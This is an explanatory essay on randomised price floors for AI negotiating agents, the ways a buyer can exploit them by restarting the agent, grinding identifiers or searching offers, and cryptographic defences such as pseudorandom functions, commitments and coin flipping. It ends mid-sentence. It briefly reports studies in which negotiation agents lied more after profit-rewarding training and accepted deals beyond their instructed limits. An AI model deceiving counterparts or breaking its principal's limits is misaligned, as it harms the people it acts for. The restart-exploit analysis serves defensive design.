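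Over the year, most of them failed to build on their best prices. Fan and colleagues looked at 8,647 repeat purchases and measured how much each cost above the lowest price the agent had already paid that supplier for that item. They then shuffled the order of each agent's prices and measured again. An agent that held on to its best price should overpay less than the shuffled version. Only two models did, Qwen3.8-Max-Preview by 17% and Gemini 3.5 Flash by 8%, while the median model overpaid 37% more than its shuffled version. (The benchmark comes largely from the Qwen team at Alibaba, which makes the model in first place.)

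One possible reason is that the agents forget. The benchmark deletes an agent's oldest messages when the record gets too long, and the agents made little use of the notes they could keep. Ana should not rely on this weakness, because Ben can have an ordinary program remember the lowest price.

### Rehearsing against an imitation

An exploiter without a copy of Ana's agent can try to build an imitation. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, had language models repeatedly play the same bargaining games against each other. In one game, the seller's cost is 43 and the buyer's budget is 63, and neither side knows the other's figure. Before each move, their agent drafts five messages, each based on a different strategy. A second model with the record of earlier games then plays the opponent while the agent acts out the rest of the negotiation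 from each draft. The agent sends the message that led to the best simulated result.

Compared with the same model without rehearsal, Claude Sonnet 4 gained 3.0 as a buyer and 2.8 as a seller, Qwen3 gained 10.0 and 18.5, and Llama 3.3 gained 4.8 and 14.7. The table of results gives no unit, so the figures are mainly useful for comparing methods. When Claude used its longer thinking mode instead, it gained 2.0 as a buyer and lost 1.5 as a seller. Across this game and a second one, in which the players swap resources, rehearsal was the best method in 11 of 12 comparisons, though sometimes by a very small margin.

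An agent that picks the best of five rehearsals is redrawing its own messages, which resembles redrawing the opponent's limit. But that limit stays fixed, and the rehearsals can't reveal it because the imitation of the opponent has no access to it.

In another test, Liu and colleagues drew a new cost for the seller at the start of each game, which gave the seller a random floor. The buyer's agent still did well. They conclude that it had learned how the seller behaves and had not just memorised a number.

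### Knowing the other side's limit

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) found that language models failed to exploit the other side's price limit when they knew it exactly. In each trial, a program drew the seller's limit from the lower half of a price range and the buyer's from the upper half. For a kilogram of rice, the halves were $1.20 to $2.10 and $2.10 to $3.00. Both sides named a price in each of up to six rounds, and they traded at the midpoint as soon as the bid reached the ask. In some trials, one side knew its opponent's exact limit, while the opponent knew only the range.

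Buyers who knew the seller's limit got 32% to 37% of the gain from trade, depending on the model, compared with 40% to 53% when neither side knew the other's limit. Sellers who knew the buyer's limit got 28% to 42%, compared with 46% to 60% when neither side knew. So all five models did worse in both roles when they had the other side's leaked draw. Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain that the uninformed side made a high opening demand and the informed side moved towards it.

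This doesn't make a leak safe for Ana, because a simple script like the one in *Faithful Delegates?* can still take the whole gain. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also found that agents got better deals and lied more after training that rewarded profit.

In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that leaks did help when the counterpart was a program. The program has a hidden limit, urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). In one version of the test, the agent has to infer these from the conversation. In another it gets the exact probabilities a perfect reasoner would assign to them, and in a third it gets the actual values. The researchers compared the results with those of a near-optimal strategy they had computed for the simulation.

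The stronger models gained much more from knowing the draw than from knowing the distribution. The exact probabilities closed only 1% of Claude Opus 4.7's gap to the computed strategy, while the actual values took it past that strategy. Claude Opus 4.6 closed 18% of the gap with the probabilities and another 53% with the actual values. Neither kind of information helped the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini much.

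The two studies probably disagree because their opponents differed. The program concedes towards its limit by rule and may accept any offer that meets that limit, whereas another language model may keep holding out for more. The leak also included the program's urgency and stance.

Without such help, the agents learned little as they bargained. Zhang and colleagues asked them in every round what they believed about the counterpart, and the frontier models' errors stayed flat or grew over ten rounds. Most of the error, though, was about the counterpart's stance, with less about the counterpart's limit.

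An agent can also give away its own limit without stating it. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that buyer agents with large budgets settled more readily and got smaller discounts on the same products, even though all buyer agents were instructed to get the lowest possible price. If Ana's agent reads its drawn floor in its instructions, its behaviour may leak the draw in the same way. She can avoid this by keeping the floor in a separate program that checks each offer and sends the model only a decision to accept or reject it.

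### Deals beyond the agent's own limit

Zhu and colleagues also found that some buyers exceeded their budgets and some sellers sold below cost, although their instructions were to reject such deals. Zhu and colleagues tested older models, such as GPT-3.5 and o3, and most of the newer models do much better. Zhang and colleagues put each of 13 models through 600 negotiations in which no price could suit both sides. Twelve never made a deal, and the other made one.

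Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied 9,840 negotiations in which a buyer and a seller had to agree on both a quantity and a payment. Models in the weakest of three tiers accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and 0.0% for the top tier.

An error rate of 0.6% may be tolerable in a single session, but Ben may get many. If each session independently had a 0.6% chance of ending in a sale at a loss to Ana, a hundred sessions would produce at least one such sale 45% of the time. At 19.2%, ten sessions would produce at least one 88% of the time. The agent's mistakes then act like a random floor that Ana never chose and that can fall below her true value. Ben could buy her $50 desk for less than $50, which no number of redraws would allow if the agent kept to its floor.

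The real risk could be lower, because Liang and Xu counted losses on either side and their game is more complicated than the sale of a desk. It could also be higher, because Ben could look for messages that make mistakes more likely and reuse them in every session. Liang and Xu regard an automatic profit check as necessary for the weaker models. If Ana has a program block every deal below the drawn floor, the model's mistakes can't make her sell for less than that floor. But Ben can still restart the agent until the program draws a low one.

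### An experiment with restarts

None of these experiments let a buyer keep restarting a seller with a random floor until the seller accepted. Such an experiment would be easy to build from the example of Ana's desk. A program draws the floor uniformly between $50 and $100 and blocks any sale below it, while a language model negotiates for the seller. The buyer gets up to ten sessions and can close the deal in any of them. The program draws a new floor for each session in half the trials and uses a single floor for all ten sessions in the rest.

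A scripted buyer would provide the benchmark. If the floor is redrawn each session, the seller averages $9.69 above her true value, as in the desk sale with ten free draws. If all sessions share one floor, the buyer gains nothing by repeating a failed offer, so he does best to raise his offer in equal steps from $54.55 to $95.45. The seller then averages $22.73 above her true value, so she loses about $13 when the floor is redrawn each session.

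It is harder to predict how language models would behave as buyers, though the low number of refusals in *E-Commerce Bench* suggests that many would accept a mediocre price in the first session. The experiment should tell some of them that a restart brings a new floor and leave others to find out. It could also compare sellers that have the floor in their instructions with sellers that don't, to see how much the conversation reveals about the floor.

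A further variation could have the language model choose the floor itself, to test whether it can draw from a stated distribution unaided. A model picks a number using probabilities it learned in training, so telling it to make every price equally likely doesn't guarantee that it will. Researchers could ask the model for a floor several thousand times in fresh sessions and compare the tally with an even spread. A model set to always pick the most likely next word will tend to name the same floor in every session, which would stop redraws but let an exploiter learn the floor by running a copy of the model.

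## A secret seed that fixes one draw per transaction

Ben gains from restarting Ana's agent because the agent draws a new floor each time. Ana can prevent this by having the agent compute its floor from a secret number and the name of the sale. The same sale then has the same floor after every restart, even if the agent remembers nothing, and Ben can't work out the floor without the secret number.

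### From a key to a price

The secret number is a *key*, k, which Ana generates at random and keeps where Ben can't read it. The name of the sale is a *transaction identifier*, t, such as "desk 12". The agent feeds both into a *pseudorandom function*, written PRF_k(t). The same key and identifier always produce the same output, but to anyone without the key, the outputs for different identifiers look like unrelated random numbers.

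To set the floor for the desk, the agent takes four steps:

1. It looks up t in Ana's records.
2. It computes PRF_k(t), typically a whole number from 0 to 2^256 − 1.
3. It divides the result by 2^256, which gives a number u between 0 and 1.
4. It finds the price p at which F(p) = u, where F(p) = (p − 50)/50 is the chance that a floor is at or below p.

The last step gives p = 50 + 50u, so if u is 0.37, the floor is $68.50. To Ben, every floor from $50 to $100 is equally likely, so if he can make only one offer, his best offer is still $75.

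The same method works for any distribution. Ana's hat held six slips from $200 to $250, so she can divide the range from 0 to 1 into six equal parts, one for each slip. A u of 0.37 falls in the third part, which gives $220. The price that hedges against unknown demand is drawn between $68.39 and $100 using the formula p = 50 + 50e^(u−1), and the same u gives $76.63.

The calculation doesn't depend on when the agent runs, which server it runs on, or what happened in earlier sessions. If Ben restarts the agent forty times, it computes $68.50 each time. A thousand copies running at once also compute the same floor without exchanging messages, as long as they all use the same key.

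An ordinary random-number generator with a fixed seed is not enough, because each draw depends on how many numbers the agent has already used. If a restart resets the sequence, every item gets the same first number, and a buyer who learns one floor can work out the rest. If the sequence continues after a restart, Ben gets the next number, which is a redraw.

The key matters because t is usually not secret. If the agent computed u from "desk 12" alone with a public formula, Ben could do the same and would know the draw for everything Ana sells. A short key is little better. A six-digit key has a million possible values. Once Ben has found the floor of one item to the cent, only about one key in 5,000 fits, which leaves around 200. A second floor will probably identify the right one. With a random key of 128 bits or more, he could never try them all, however many floors he had found.

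Changing the key changes every floor, so if Ana replaces it mid-sale, Ben gets a redraw. She can avoid this by recording which key goes with each item when she lists it. Ben has to trust that she uses the key she says she uses, unless she can prove that the draw is correct.

### What the identifier should contain

Each value of t has one draw, so if Ben can change t, he can redraw.

If t is the session number, Ben can get a new floor by opening a new session, just as he could when the agent drew floors at random. Using the time of day as t has the same fault, which the Meebits buyer exploited.

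Ana might use the item and Ben's offer instead, so that t is "desk 12, $60.00". Repeating an offer is now pointless, but every other price, such as $60.01, has its own floor. Ben can start at $50.01 and go up a cent at a time. Each offer is unlikely to succeed, but on average he gets the desk for about $50.88 after some 88 offers. Including any other detail he controls in t, such as the delivery date or the wording of his message, would also give him new draws. Cryptographers call this *grinding*, which means trying many inputs and keeping the one with a favourable result.

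If t is the buyer's account, restarts and new offers don't help Ben, but new accounts do, so his cost per draw is the cost of an account. If an account costs $2 and allows only one offer, he offers $60, as he did when each redraw cost $2, and Ana gains $10. If each account allows unlimited offers, he gradually raises his offer to $64.14, moves to a new account if that fails, and pays $57.07 for the desk on average. Ana's gain falls to $7.07. Identity checks would make false accounts more expensive, but ten friends with genuine accounts could still compare their floors and have the one with the lowest floor buy the desk.

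The remaining choice is a serial number that Ana assigns to the item. Everybody who asks about desk 12 then faces the same $68.50, and Ben can't change it by restarting the agent, rewording his offer or opening new accounts.

This works for a single desk, but a shop with a hundred identical desks has a hundred floors, and the lowest averages about $50.50. Ben can make the same low offer on each desk in turn, then raise it by a cent and repeat. For interchangeable goods, t should therefore identify the model, not the individual item. The shop then has one floor for the whole line, so a bad draw affects every sale. Adding the month to t would spread the risk, but patient buyers could wait for a month with a low floor.

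Ana's own records should also supply the exact text of t. "Desk 12" and "desk 12" give unrelated outputs, so if the agent copies the item's name from Ben's message, Ben can redraw by adding a space.

These rules assume that the seller needs protection. If Ben's agent has a random price ceiling and Ana is the exploiter, Ana's serial number is a poor choice of identifier, since she can get a new draw by withdrawing the desk and listing it again as desk 13. Ben's agent should use a number from his own shopping list. In either case, the identifier should come from the side that set the random limit.

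### When Ben can find the floor

A fixed floor doesn't stop Ben from looking for it. He can offer $50.01, $50.02 and so on until the agent accepts $68.50, which takes 1,850 offers. He can't speed this up by starting in the middle and narrowing the range from both sides, because the first offer that succeeds is a sale. (On an offline copy with the key, where acceptances don't count, that method would take at most 13 offers.)

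In the desk example, Ben's search doesn't harm Ana. He ends up paying the floor, so the random floor becomes a firm price that he had to discover. Ana gains $25 on average instead of $12.50, just as she does when the draw leaks.

Ben's search also does no harm when Ana chose a random price to hedge against unknown demand, because Bergemann and Schlag's guarantee already allows for a buyer who sees the price. With free redraws, her worst-case regret is $31.61. Computing the price from the item's identifier brings it back to $18.39, whether she posts the price or Ben finds it by trial.

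The bicycle case is different because a hidden slip made Ben bid at or near the top of Ana's range. If he can search for the slip, he pays only the amount on it.

Suppose floors are spread evenly over a range of width L that starts at Ana's true minimum, and Ben values the desk at V above that minimum. When V is between L and 2L, his best single offer is V/2 above her minimum and succeeds with probability V/(2L), so it earns her V²/(4L) on average. If he can find the floor, she earns L/2 on average. The two are equal when V is √2 times L. With floors from $50 to $100, Ana therefore earns more by holding a buyer to one offer if the buyer values the desk at more than $120.71, and by allowing a search if the value is lower.

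In the ultimatum game, the search is very harmful because it lets Ben keep about $8.47 of the $10 on average, as much as when he learned u in advance. With only two offers, he can earn $7.50 on average by asking for all $10, which succeeds half the time, and, if that fails, proposing an even split, which always succeeds. Ten well-chosen offers earn him about $8.34.

| Sale with a fixed draw | Ana's average gain with one offer | Ana's average gain with unlimited offers |
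|---|---|---|
| Desk | $12.50 | $25 |
| Bicycle | about $33 or $50 | $25 |
| $10 ultimatum game | $5 | $1.53 |

### Allowing only one offer

For the bicycle and the ultimatum game, Ana needs a *one-offer rule*, under which the agent answers one offer per transaction and refuses all others. No choice of identifier can provide this by itself, because a restarted agent remembers nothing and its answer can depend only on the key, the identifier and the offer. Each offer for a given item therefore has a fixed answer, so Ben can try offers from the lowest up and pay the lowest price that Ana's rule accepts, whatever rule she programs.

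She therefore needs a record that survives a restart of the agent. Before the agent answers, it writes the offer to an external database, and if the database already holds a different offer for the same transaction, it refuses the new one. If the agent answered before recording the offer, Ben could send fifty different offers at the same moment and get fifty answers. The record should hold the offer itself, not just a mark that someone has made one, so that if the connection fails and Ben resends the same offer, the agent can work out the same answer and he learns nothing extra.

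Ana must also decide whose offers to count. If she allows only one offer per item, a rival can block the bicycle's sale by offering $1. If she allows one per account, Ben can open more accounts. She can instead compute the floor from the item and count offers by account, so that false accounts give Ben more guesses but no new floors. For the desk, Ana gains $22.73 on average with ten guesses at one floor, compared with $9.69 if each account has its own floor. This isn't good enough for the ultimatum game, where a second account is nearly as useful to Ben as a hundredth.

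Even when the rule works, it can block a sale that both sides want. If Ben offers $210 for the bicycle, the number on the slip is $220, and he comes back with $240, the agent has to turn him down. Ana loses little if there are other buyers, but if Ben is the only one, she is left with the bicycle. She will be tempted to list it again under a new number, and if Ben expects that, the first refusal is no longer final, because he can get another draw after a short wait.

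### Reset attacks in cryptography

Since at least 1999, cryptographers have studied programs that an attacker can restart. They started from the opposite danger, in which the attacker wants the program to reuse the same random numbers instead of drawing new ones.

In a zero-knowledge proof, a *prover* convinces a *verifier* that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The prover uses random numbers to hide its secret. In *Resettable zero-knowledge (extended abstract)*, Canetti, Goldreich and colleagues (2000) considered a verifier who can reset the prover to its initial state any number of times and force it to reuse its random numbers. They found that all zero-knowledge proofs then known were "trivially breakable" by such a verifier, and they introduced *resettable zero-knowledge* for proofs that withstand these resets. According to the abstract of an earlier version, *Resettable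 Zero-Knowledge* (1999), ordinary smart cards can be reset in this way.

*Identification Protocols Secure against Reset Attacks* (Bellare, Fischlin and colleagues, 2001) gives an example of the damage. A smart card identifies itself by showing that it knows a secret number s. All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a large number N, and both N and the square of s are public. With a suitable N of several hundred digits, nobody can feasibly work out s from its square.

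The card picks a random number r and sends its square. The card reader then sends a challenge of either 0 or 1. If it is 0, the card replies with r, and if it is 1, with r times s. The reader can check either reply using the squares of r and s. Each reply by itself looks like a random number, so the reader learns nothing about s. An impostor can prepare for one challenge but not for both, so he will probably fail if the reader repeats the test several times.

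An attacker who can reset the card sends challenge 0 and gets r. He then resets the card to just before the challenge, sends 1 and gets r times s. He divides the second reply by the first to get s. For example, let N be 77, s be 10 and r be 6. The card sends 36, then replies 6 to challenge 0 and 60 to challenge 1, and 60 divided by 6 is 10. Bellare and colleagues explain that an attacker might reset a real card by disconnecting its battery, or by making a device crash so that it resumes from an older state. The same attack breaks every identification scheme that works by proving knowledge of a secret, because the field defines a prover as "knowing" a secret if someone who could reset the prover could extract it.

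Ben's search for a fixed floor is a mild version of this attack. He makes one offer after another, the agent uses the same u to answer each, and the answers together reveal u.

Bellare and colleagues offer several remedies. In one, the reader sends a random message and the card signs it with a method that uses no random numbers and keeps no records. Resetting the card then achieves nothing, because the card has no random numbers to reuse. For Ana, the equivalent is a fixed price.

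The other remedy is close to Ana's construction. The reader first sends a commitment to its challenge, a sealed value that it can open later but not change. The card computes its random numbers by applying a pseudorandom function to that commitment, and the reader opens it only afterwards. If an attacker resets the card and sends the same commitment, he can open it only to the same challenge, so he gets the same reply as before. If he commits to a different challenge, the card uses what Bellare and colleagues call "virtually independent randomness", and he can't combine the two replies. They prove that a resetting attacker does hardly better than one who can't reset, unless he can break the pseudorandom function or the commitment.

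Copying this remedy exactly would let Ben redraw Ana's floor. Her t would be Ben's commitment to his offer, and since a commitment contains random padding, he could seal an offer of $50.01 thousands of times and get a new floor each time. The card can safely give out new random numbers because none of them helps an attacker more than another, but Ana's random numbers are prices, and Ben benefits from low ones. Her identifier therefore has to stay the same whatever Ben changes. This prevents redraws but forces the agent to reuse its draw, so Ana must either accept that Ben can find the floor or keep a record that limits his offers.

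If both agents have random limits, either may be restarted. Cryptographers later studied the corresponding cases. *Resettably-Sound Zero-Knowledge and its Applications* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2001) covers a prover who resets the verifier, and *Resettably Secure Computation* (Goyal and Sahai) extends the question from proofs to more general two-party computations.

### Payment authorisations as identifiers

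A buyer who pays through an AI agent may first have to sign an authorisation, which might seem to be a ready-made transaction identifier. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses such authorisations. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reported in April that Google had contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for logging in and now for agent payments. AP2 is at version 0.2, which The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* notes is a pre-release number, so the details may change.

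AP2's authorisations are signed documents called *mandates*. A Checkout Mandate covers what the buyer is getting and goes to the merchant. A Payment Mandate covers how he pays and goes to the firms that handle the payment. If Ben wants his agent to shop while he is away, he signs *open* mandates that set limits, such as which merchants it may use and how much it may spend. When the agent finds a deal, it signs *closed* mandates for that exact purchase.

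AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes a field called transaction_id, which is a hash of the merchant-signed checkout. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes completely if any part of the data changes. In the sample data, the checkout includes the $199 price of a pair of shoes. If Ana's agent computed its floor from this field, every price would have its own floor, and Ben could raise his offer one cent at a time and buy the desk for about $50.88.

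AP2's specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, requires the merchant to sign with a method that uses fresh random numbers, so that nobody can identify a checkout by hashing likely guesses. Signing the same checkout twice therefore produces two different hashes, and Ben gets a redraw without even changing his offer. The requirement also exposes Ana to the attack on smart cards. Bellare and colleagues warn that with many signature methods, an attacker can forge signatures if he gets the signer to reuse its random numbers for different messages. The program that signs Ana's checkouts must therefore be out of Ben's reach as well.

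A second field, conditional_transaction_id, is the hash of the open Checkout Mandate, which Ben signs before there is a final price. Ben can still get a new hash for the same desk by signing a new mandate, because his side writes the mandate and it includes the time of signing and random padding. Each new mandate takes him a little effort, since he has to approve it on a screen that checks his identity, for instance with a fingerprint. If he values the effort of each approval at 10 cents, his best offer for the desk is $52.24.

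Ana could also try the number that identifies Ben's card or other means of payment. This has the same weakness as an account, since he may have several cards. Another problem is that the number appears in the Payment Mandate, which AP2 doesn't normally send to the merchant.

AP2 has a rule that resembles a one-offer rule but doesn't limit the number of offers. A shopping agent that has presented an open mandate must not present another until it receives a receipt rejecting the first. This keeps the agent from buying the same thing twice, but Ana's refusal produces the receipt that lets Ben's agent try again. AP2 treats every AI agent as a potential attacker, but the attacks it lists mainly involve misusing a mandate or spending the buyer's money on the wrong thing, and a buyer who keeps asking for a lower floor breaks none of its rules.

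The open mandate would work much better for a buyer with a random ceiling. If Ben's agent computes its ceiling from the hash of a mandate that Ben signed, the ceiling stays the same for the whole shopping task, because a seller can restart the agent as often as she likes but can't sign a new mandate for him. AP2 requires all its checks to run in deterministic code even when a language model handles the conversation, and the agent should calculate the ceiling in such code too.

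Ana needs an identifier for buyers that somebody other than the buyer issues. One possible source is Intent Intelligence, a framework that American Express published on 13 October 2026, according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026). The customer approves a set of instructions, such as the merchant and the maximum budget, and the system then creates an Intent ID. This happens before the customer's AI agent buys anything, as The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework* explains, so the ID doesn't depend on the final price. EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for card payments, is working on a way for the firms involved in a payment to look up what the customer authorised, as reported in PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

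An Intent ID would still be a poor input for the floor, because Ben could approve the same instructions twice and get two IDs. It could help Ana count offers if she computed the floor from her own item number. For that, American Express would have to tell merchants when two IDs belong to the same customer, or refuse to issue a second ID for the same item. The framework is meant to check that a purchase matches what the customer approved, which requires neither. The company told Digital Commerce 360 that it had no live integrations yet.

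## Committing to the draw before any offer

With a secret seed, Ben has to take Ana's word for the floor. If he offers $75 for the desk and her agent refuses, he can't tell whether the floor was higher or the agent is bluffing to get a higher offer. Ana can rule out the bluff by publishing a *commitment*, a value that fixes the floor without revealing it.

### Sealing a price

Suppose the agent has computed a floor of $68.50 for desk 12. It picks a long random number, the *blinding value*, joins it to the price and publishes the hash of the result. To *open* the commitment later, it reveals the price and the blinding value, and Ben hashes them to check whether they match the published hash. *Towards reliable and transparent vaccine phase III trials with smart contracts* (2021) describes this as a common way to build a commitment.

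A commitment must be *hiding*, meaning Ben can't work out the price from the hash. It must also be *binding*, meaning Ana can't find a second price and blinding value with the same hash.

The blinding value keeps the price hidden. If Ana hashed the price alone, Ben could hash all 5,001 prices from $50.00 to $100.00 in well under a second to find the match. *Randomization and Fair Judgment in Law and Science* (2020) recommends adding a large random mask for this reason, so that the number of possible guesses rivals the number of atoms in the Earth. Each item needs its own blinding value. If two desks shared one, opening the first desk's commitment would reveal it, and Ben could then try every price on the second.

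Careless formatting can break binding. If the program simply joins the digits, 6850 followed by 123 gives the same string as 685 followed by 0123, so Ana could open the commitment as either $68.50 or $6.85. Giving the price a fixed number of digits prevents this.

### One sale from start to finish

A sale with a commitment has four steps:

1. **Commit.** The agent publishes the hash in the listing for desk 12 before it takes any offers.
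2. **Lock.** Ben sends a signed offer of $75, which he can't withdraw or change for an hour.
3. **Open.** The agent reveals $68.50 and the blinding value.
4. **Settle.** Ben checks the hash. His offer is above the floor, so he pays $75 and gets the desk.

If the agent opened the commitment before Ben's offer was final, Ben would cut his offer to $68.50. If Ben offers $60 and the agent refuses, opening the commitment proves that the refusal was honest, but it also reveals the floor, so Ben can come back with exactly $68.50. That would hurt Ana in the bicycle sale, though not here.

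The commitment matters more when the buyer pays the floor instead of his own offer. Ben names the most he would pay, and if that is at least the floor of $68.50, he pays $68.50. The amount he names decides whether he gets the desk but not its price, so he does best to name his full $100. The desk always sells, and Ana gains $25 on average, twice what she gains from one hidden draw when he pays what he offers. Without a commitment, though, her agent could hear "$100" and reply that the floor was $100, and Ben would expect this and name less.

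*Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) recounts how Goethe used this rule to find out what a publisher thought one of his works was worth. He left his secret price with his lawyer because nobody would trust a price he could still change. The lawyer leaked it, so the publisher could bid exactly that price. Ana can use a hash instead of a lawyer to fix her price, but she still has to keep it from leaking.

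A commitment gives Ben evidence if Ana breaks the rules at his expense, but it doesn't make her keep to her floor. If Ben offers $55 and her floor is higher, she can accept without ever opening the commitment, and he won't complain. Keeping her from giving in requires something else, such as a program that blocks sales below her floor.

### One commitment per desk

A commitment doesn't stop redraws if the agent draws a new floor and publishes a new commitment in every session. Each commitment opens correctly, but with a hundred sessions Ben still very probably gets the desk for $52.26.

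The item needs one published commitment, and the agent must refuse to trade under any other. An agent with no memory can do this by computing both the floor and the blinding value from the secret key and the transaction identifier. It then computes the same commitment after every restart and can always open it.

Ben needs this rule as much as Ana does. If she published ten commitments for one desk, she could wait until he had named $100 and then open the one with the highest floor. He would pay $95.45 on average instead of $75.

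A commitment also doesn't show that Ana drew the floor at random, because a $99 floor she chose looks the same when sealed as one she drew. If Ben pays the floor, she could seal $99 every time while telling buyers that the average is $75.

If Ben pays his own offer, Ana has the opposite temptation. He offers $75 because he believes that every floor from $50 to $100 is equally likely, so she could secretly seal $50, sell every time and gain $25. Buyers who compared the opened floors would soon notice and offer less. When Ana has only one desk to sell, there are no other floors to compare, and a suspicious Ben may offer less from the start. Ana therefore has her own reason to prove that the draw was random.

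### Tossing a coin together

*Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981) considers a divorced couple in different cities who want to toss a coin for the car. Neither trusts a coin that the other tosses out of sight. In the solution, both contribute to the result, and one contribution stays sealed until the other has arrived.

Ana and Ben can draw a floor in the same way. Her agent picks a whole number from 0 to 4,999, say 3,120, and publishes a commitment to it. Ben then sends a number of his own, say 3,730. They add the two, subtract 5,000 if the sum is 5,000 or more, and count the result as cents above $50. Here the sum is 6,850, so the result is 1,850 and the floor is $68.50. Neither can steer the floor, because each chooses without seeing the other's number. The floor is random if at least one of them picks at random.

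Ben still doesn't know the floor, because Ana opens her number only after his offer is final. Blum had this use in mind, where one party has to use a random number that the other can't see, even when the first party would rather choose it.

Blum's own seal relies on the difficulty of factoring. Bob publishes a number n, the product of two primes that he keeps secret. Alice picks a number x and sends him only the remainder when x² is divided by n. If n is 21 and she sends 16, four numbers below 21 have squares that leave that remainder, and a quick calculation sorts them into two pairs, 4 with 17 and 10 with 11. Bob guesses which pair contains her number, and this guess is his toss. Then she reveals her number.

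Bob can only guess, since 16 fits both pairs equally well. Alice can't switch pairs after hearing his guess, because she would need a number from each pair, and anyone who has both can factor n. For example, the difference between 10 and 4 is 6, and the largest number that divides both 6 and 21 is 3, one of Bob's primes. Blum proposed a 160-digit n, which nobody could then factor in a reasonable time.

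Joint tossing gives Ben a new way to redraw, since his number helps to set the floor. If the agent accepts a new number from him in each session, he gets a new floor each time, even if Ana's number stays the same. By raising his number by 50 each session and always offering $50.49, he is certain to meet a floor at or below his offer within the first hundred sessions. To prevent this, Ana has to accept only one number per desk and record it where a restart can't erase it.

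### Quitting after a bad result

In the toss for the car, Alice learns the result before Bob does. If she has lost, she can hang up and blame the telephone line. If they then toss again, she wins three times in four. Ana could also get a redraw by quitting, just as Ben can by restarting. Her agent can work out the floor as soon as Ben's number arrives, so it could fake a crash whenever the result was unfavorable.

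Blum relied on the courts to make the parties finish a toss that one of them had abandoned. The parties sign their messages, which also repeat the numbers involved so that the court knows "which of perhaps several transactions this is".

Cryptography alone can't remove the advantage. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved this for every two-party protocol. At every stage, each party has a fallback result that it will use if the other quits. Before they exchange any messages, the two fallbacks are independent, so in a fair toss they agree only half the time. By the end they must nearly always agree, so at some stage in between they must start to agree more often. At that point one party knows something about the result that the other doesn't, and it can quit if it dislikes what it knows.

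By Cleve's bound, if honest parties always agree and exchange messages for r rounds, one of them can shift the other's chance of heads by at least 1/(8r + 2). This minimum is 10 percentage points with one round and about 1.2 with ten. More rounds can reduce the advantage but never eliminate it.

Cleve also describes a protocol in which the parties toss many coins in turn and go with the majority. A party who quits can spoil only one toss, because the other party replaces all the missing contributions with random ones. With 101 tosses, the other hundred are evenly split only about 8% of the time, so the spoiled toss rarely decides the result. The quitter's advantage shrinks in proportion to 1/√r, more slowly than the 1/r in the lower bound.

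The usual remedy is a deposit, which a party forfeits by quitting. If the car is worth $8,000 and the loser can get a second toss by quitting, they gain $4,000 on average, so the deposit must be larger than that. An honest party whose connection really fails will also lose the deposit.

### An auctioneer with fake bids

Sealed bids have a similar problem when the auctioneer can choose which ones to open. In a second-price auction with bids of $10 and $5, the winner should pay $5, but the auctioneer can claim that someone else bid $9, and the winner cannot check.

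*Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) starts with an obvious remedy in which every bidder sends the auctioneer a commitment to a bid, the auctioneer forwards all the commitments to everyone, and the bidders open them only afterwards. The auctioneer can still invent bidders, but she has to fix their bids before she sees the real ones. If she also had to open the fake bids, each would act only as a hidden reserve price.

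But the auctioneer can leave a fake bid sealed and claim that the bidder disappeared. Suppose there is one real buyer, who is equally likely to value the item at $1 or $2, and the reserve is $1. An honest auctioneer earns $1. A dishonest one can seal a fake bid of $2 and open it only if the buyer bid $2, in which case he wins the tie and pays $2. If he bid $1, he pays the $1 reserve, so she earns $1.50 on average.

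Restarting the auction whenever a bid stays sealed would be worse, because she has already seen the honest bids.

Ferreira and Weinberg instead propose fining anyone who doesn't open a bid and giving the fine to the winner. If the fine is $1, an auctioneer who keeps her fake bid sealed receives $1 from the buyer and pays $1 back, so she averages $1 again and gains nothing by cheating. An invented bidder won't pay afterwards, so the auction would have to collect the money in advance.

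The size of the fine needed depends on how buyers' values are spread. If very high values are rare enough (technically, if the distribution has a "monotone hazard rate"), a fine equal to the best reserve price suffices for any number of bidders. For values spread evenly from $0 to $100, that fine is $50.

For some distributions, no fine is large enough to deter fake bids. Suppose the chance that a buyer values the item at more than x dollars is 1/x, for every x above 1. Any single price then earns $1 on average. The auctioneer can seal ten fake bids, spaced very far apart, wait for the real bid and charge the highest fake bid below it. However large the fine is, she can set even the lowest fake bid so high that she rarely has to pay it. She earns at least $9.80 on average after fines, nearly the $10 total of what the ten prices would each earn alone.

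The commitment scheme must also prevent people from altering each other's seals. In one well-known scheme, multiplying a sealed bid by a public number produces a valid seal for a bid $2 higher. A rival could outbid Ben by $2 without knowing his bid, wait for Ben to open his bid, and then open the higher one. Ferreira and Weinberg therefore assume a *non-malleable* scheme, which rules this out.

### Proving a refusal without revealing the floor

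When Ana opened her commitment to justify a refusal, she revealed her floor. Canetti and colleagues show how she can avoid this with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces Ben that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Suppose the possible prices are whole dollars from $0 to $7 and the hidden price is $6. Ana writes it in binary, as 110, and seals each digit separately using two public numbers, g and h. For each digit, she picks a secret random exponent, raises g to it for a 0 or h to it for a 1, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a very large prime. The result looks random either way. She can't open the same sealed digit as both a 0 and a 1 without solving the *discrete logarithm* problem, and no feasible method for that is known on ordinary computers.

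Ben says he would pay up to $4. Ana has to prove that the price is at least $5, which is 101 in binary. A three-digit binary number is at least 101 exactly when its first digit is 1 and at least one of the other two is also 1. So she proves that she knows the secret power of h behind the first seal and the one behind either the second or the third, without showing which. Ben learns only that the price is $5, $6 or $7.

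The same technique works for a second-price auction with a hidden reserve. Let the two highest bids be $80 and $70:

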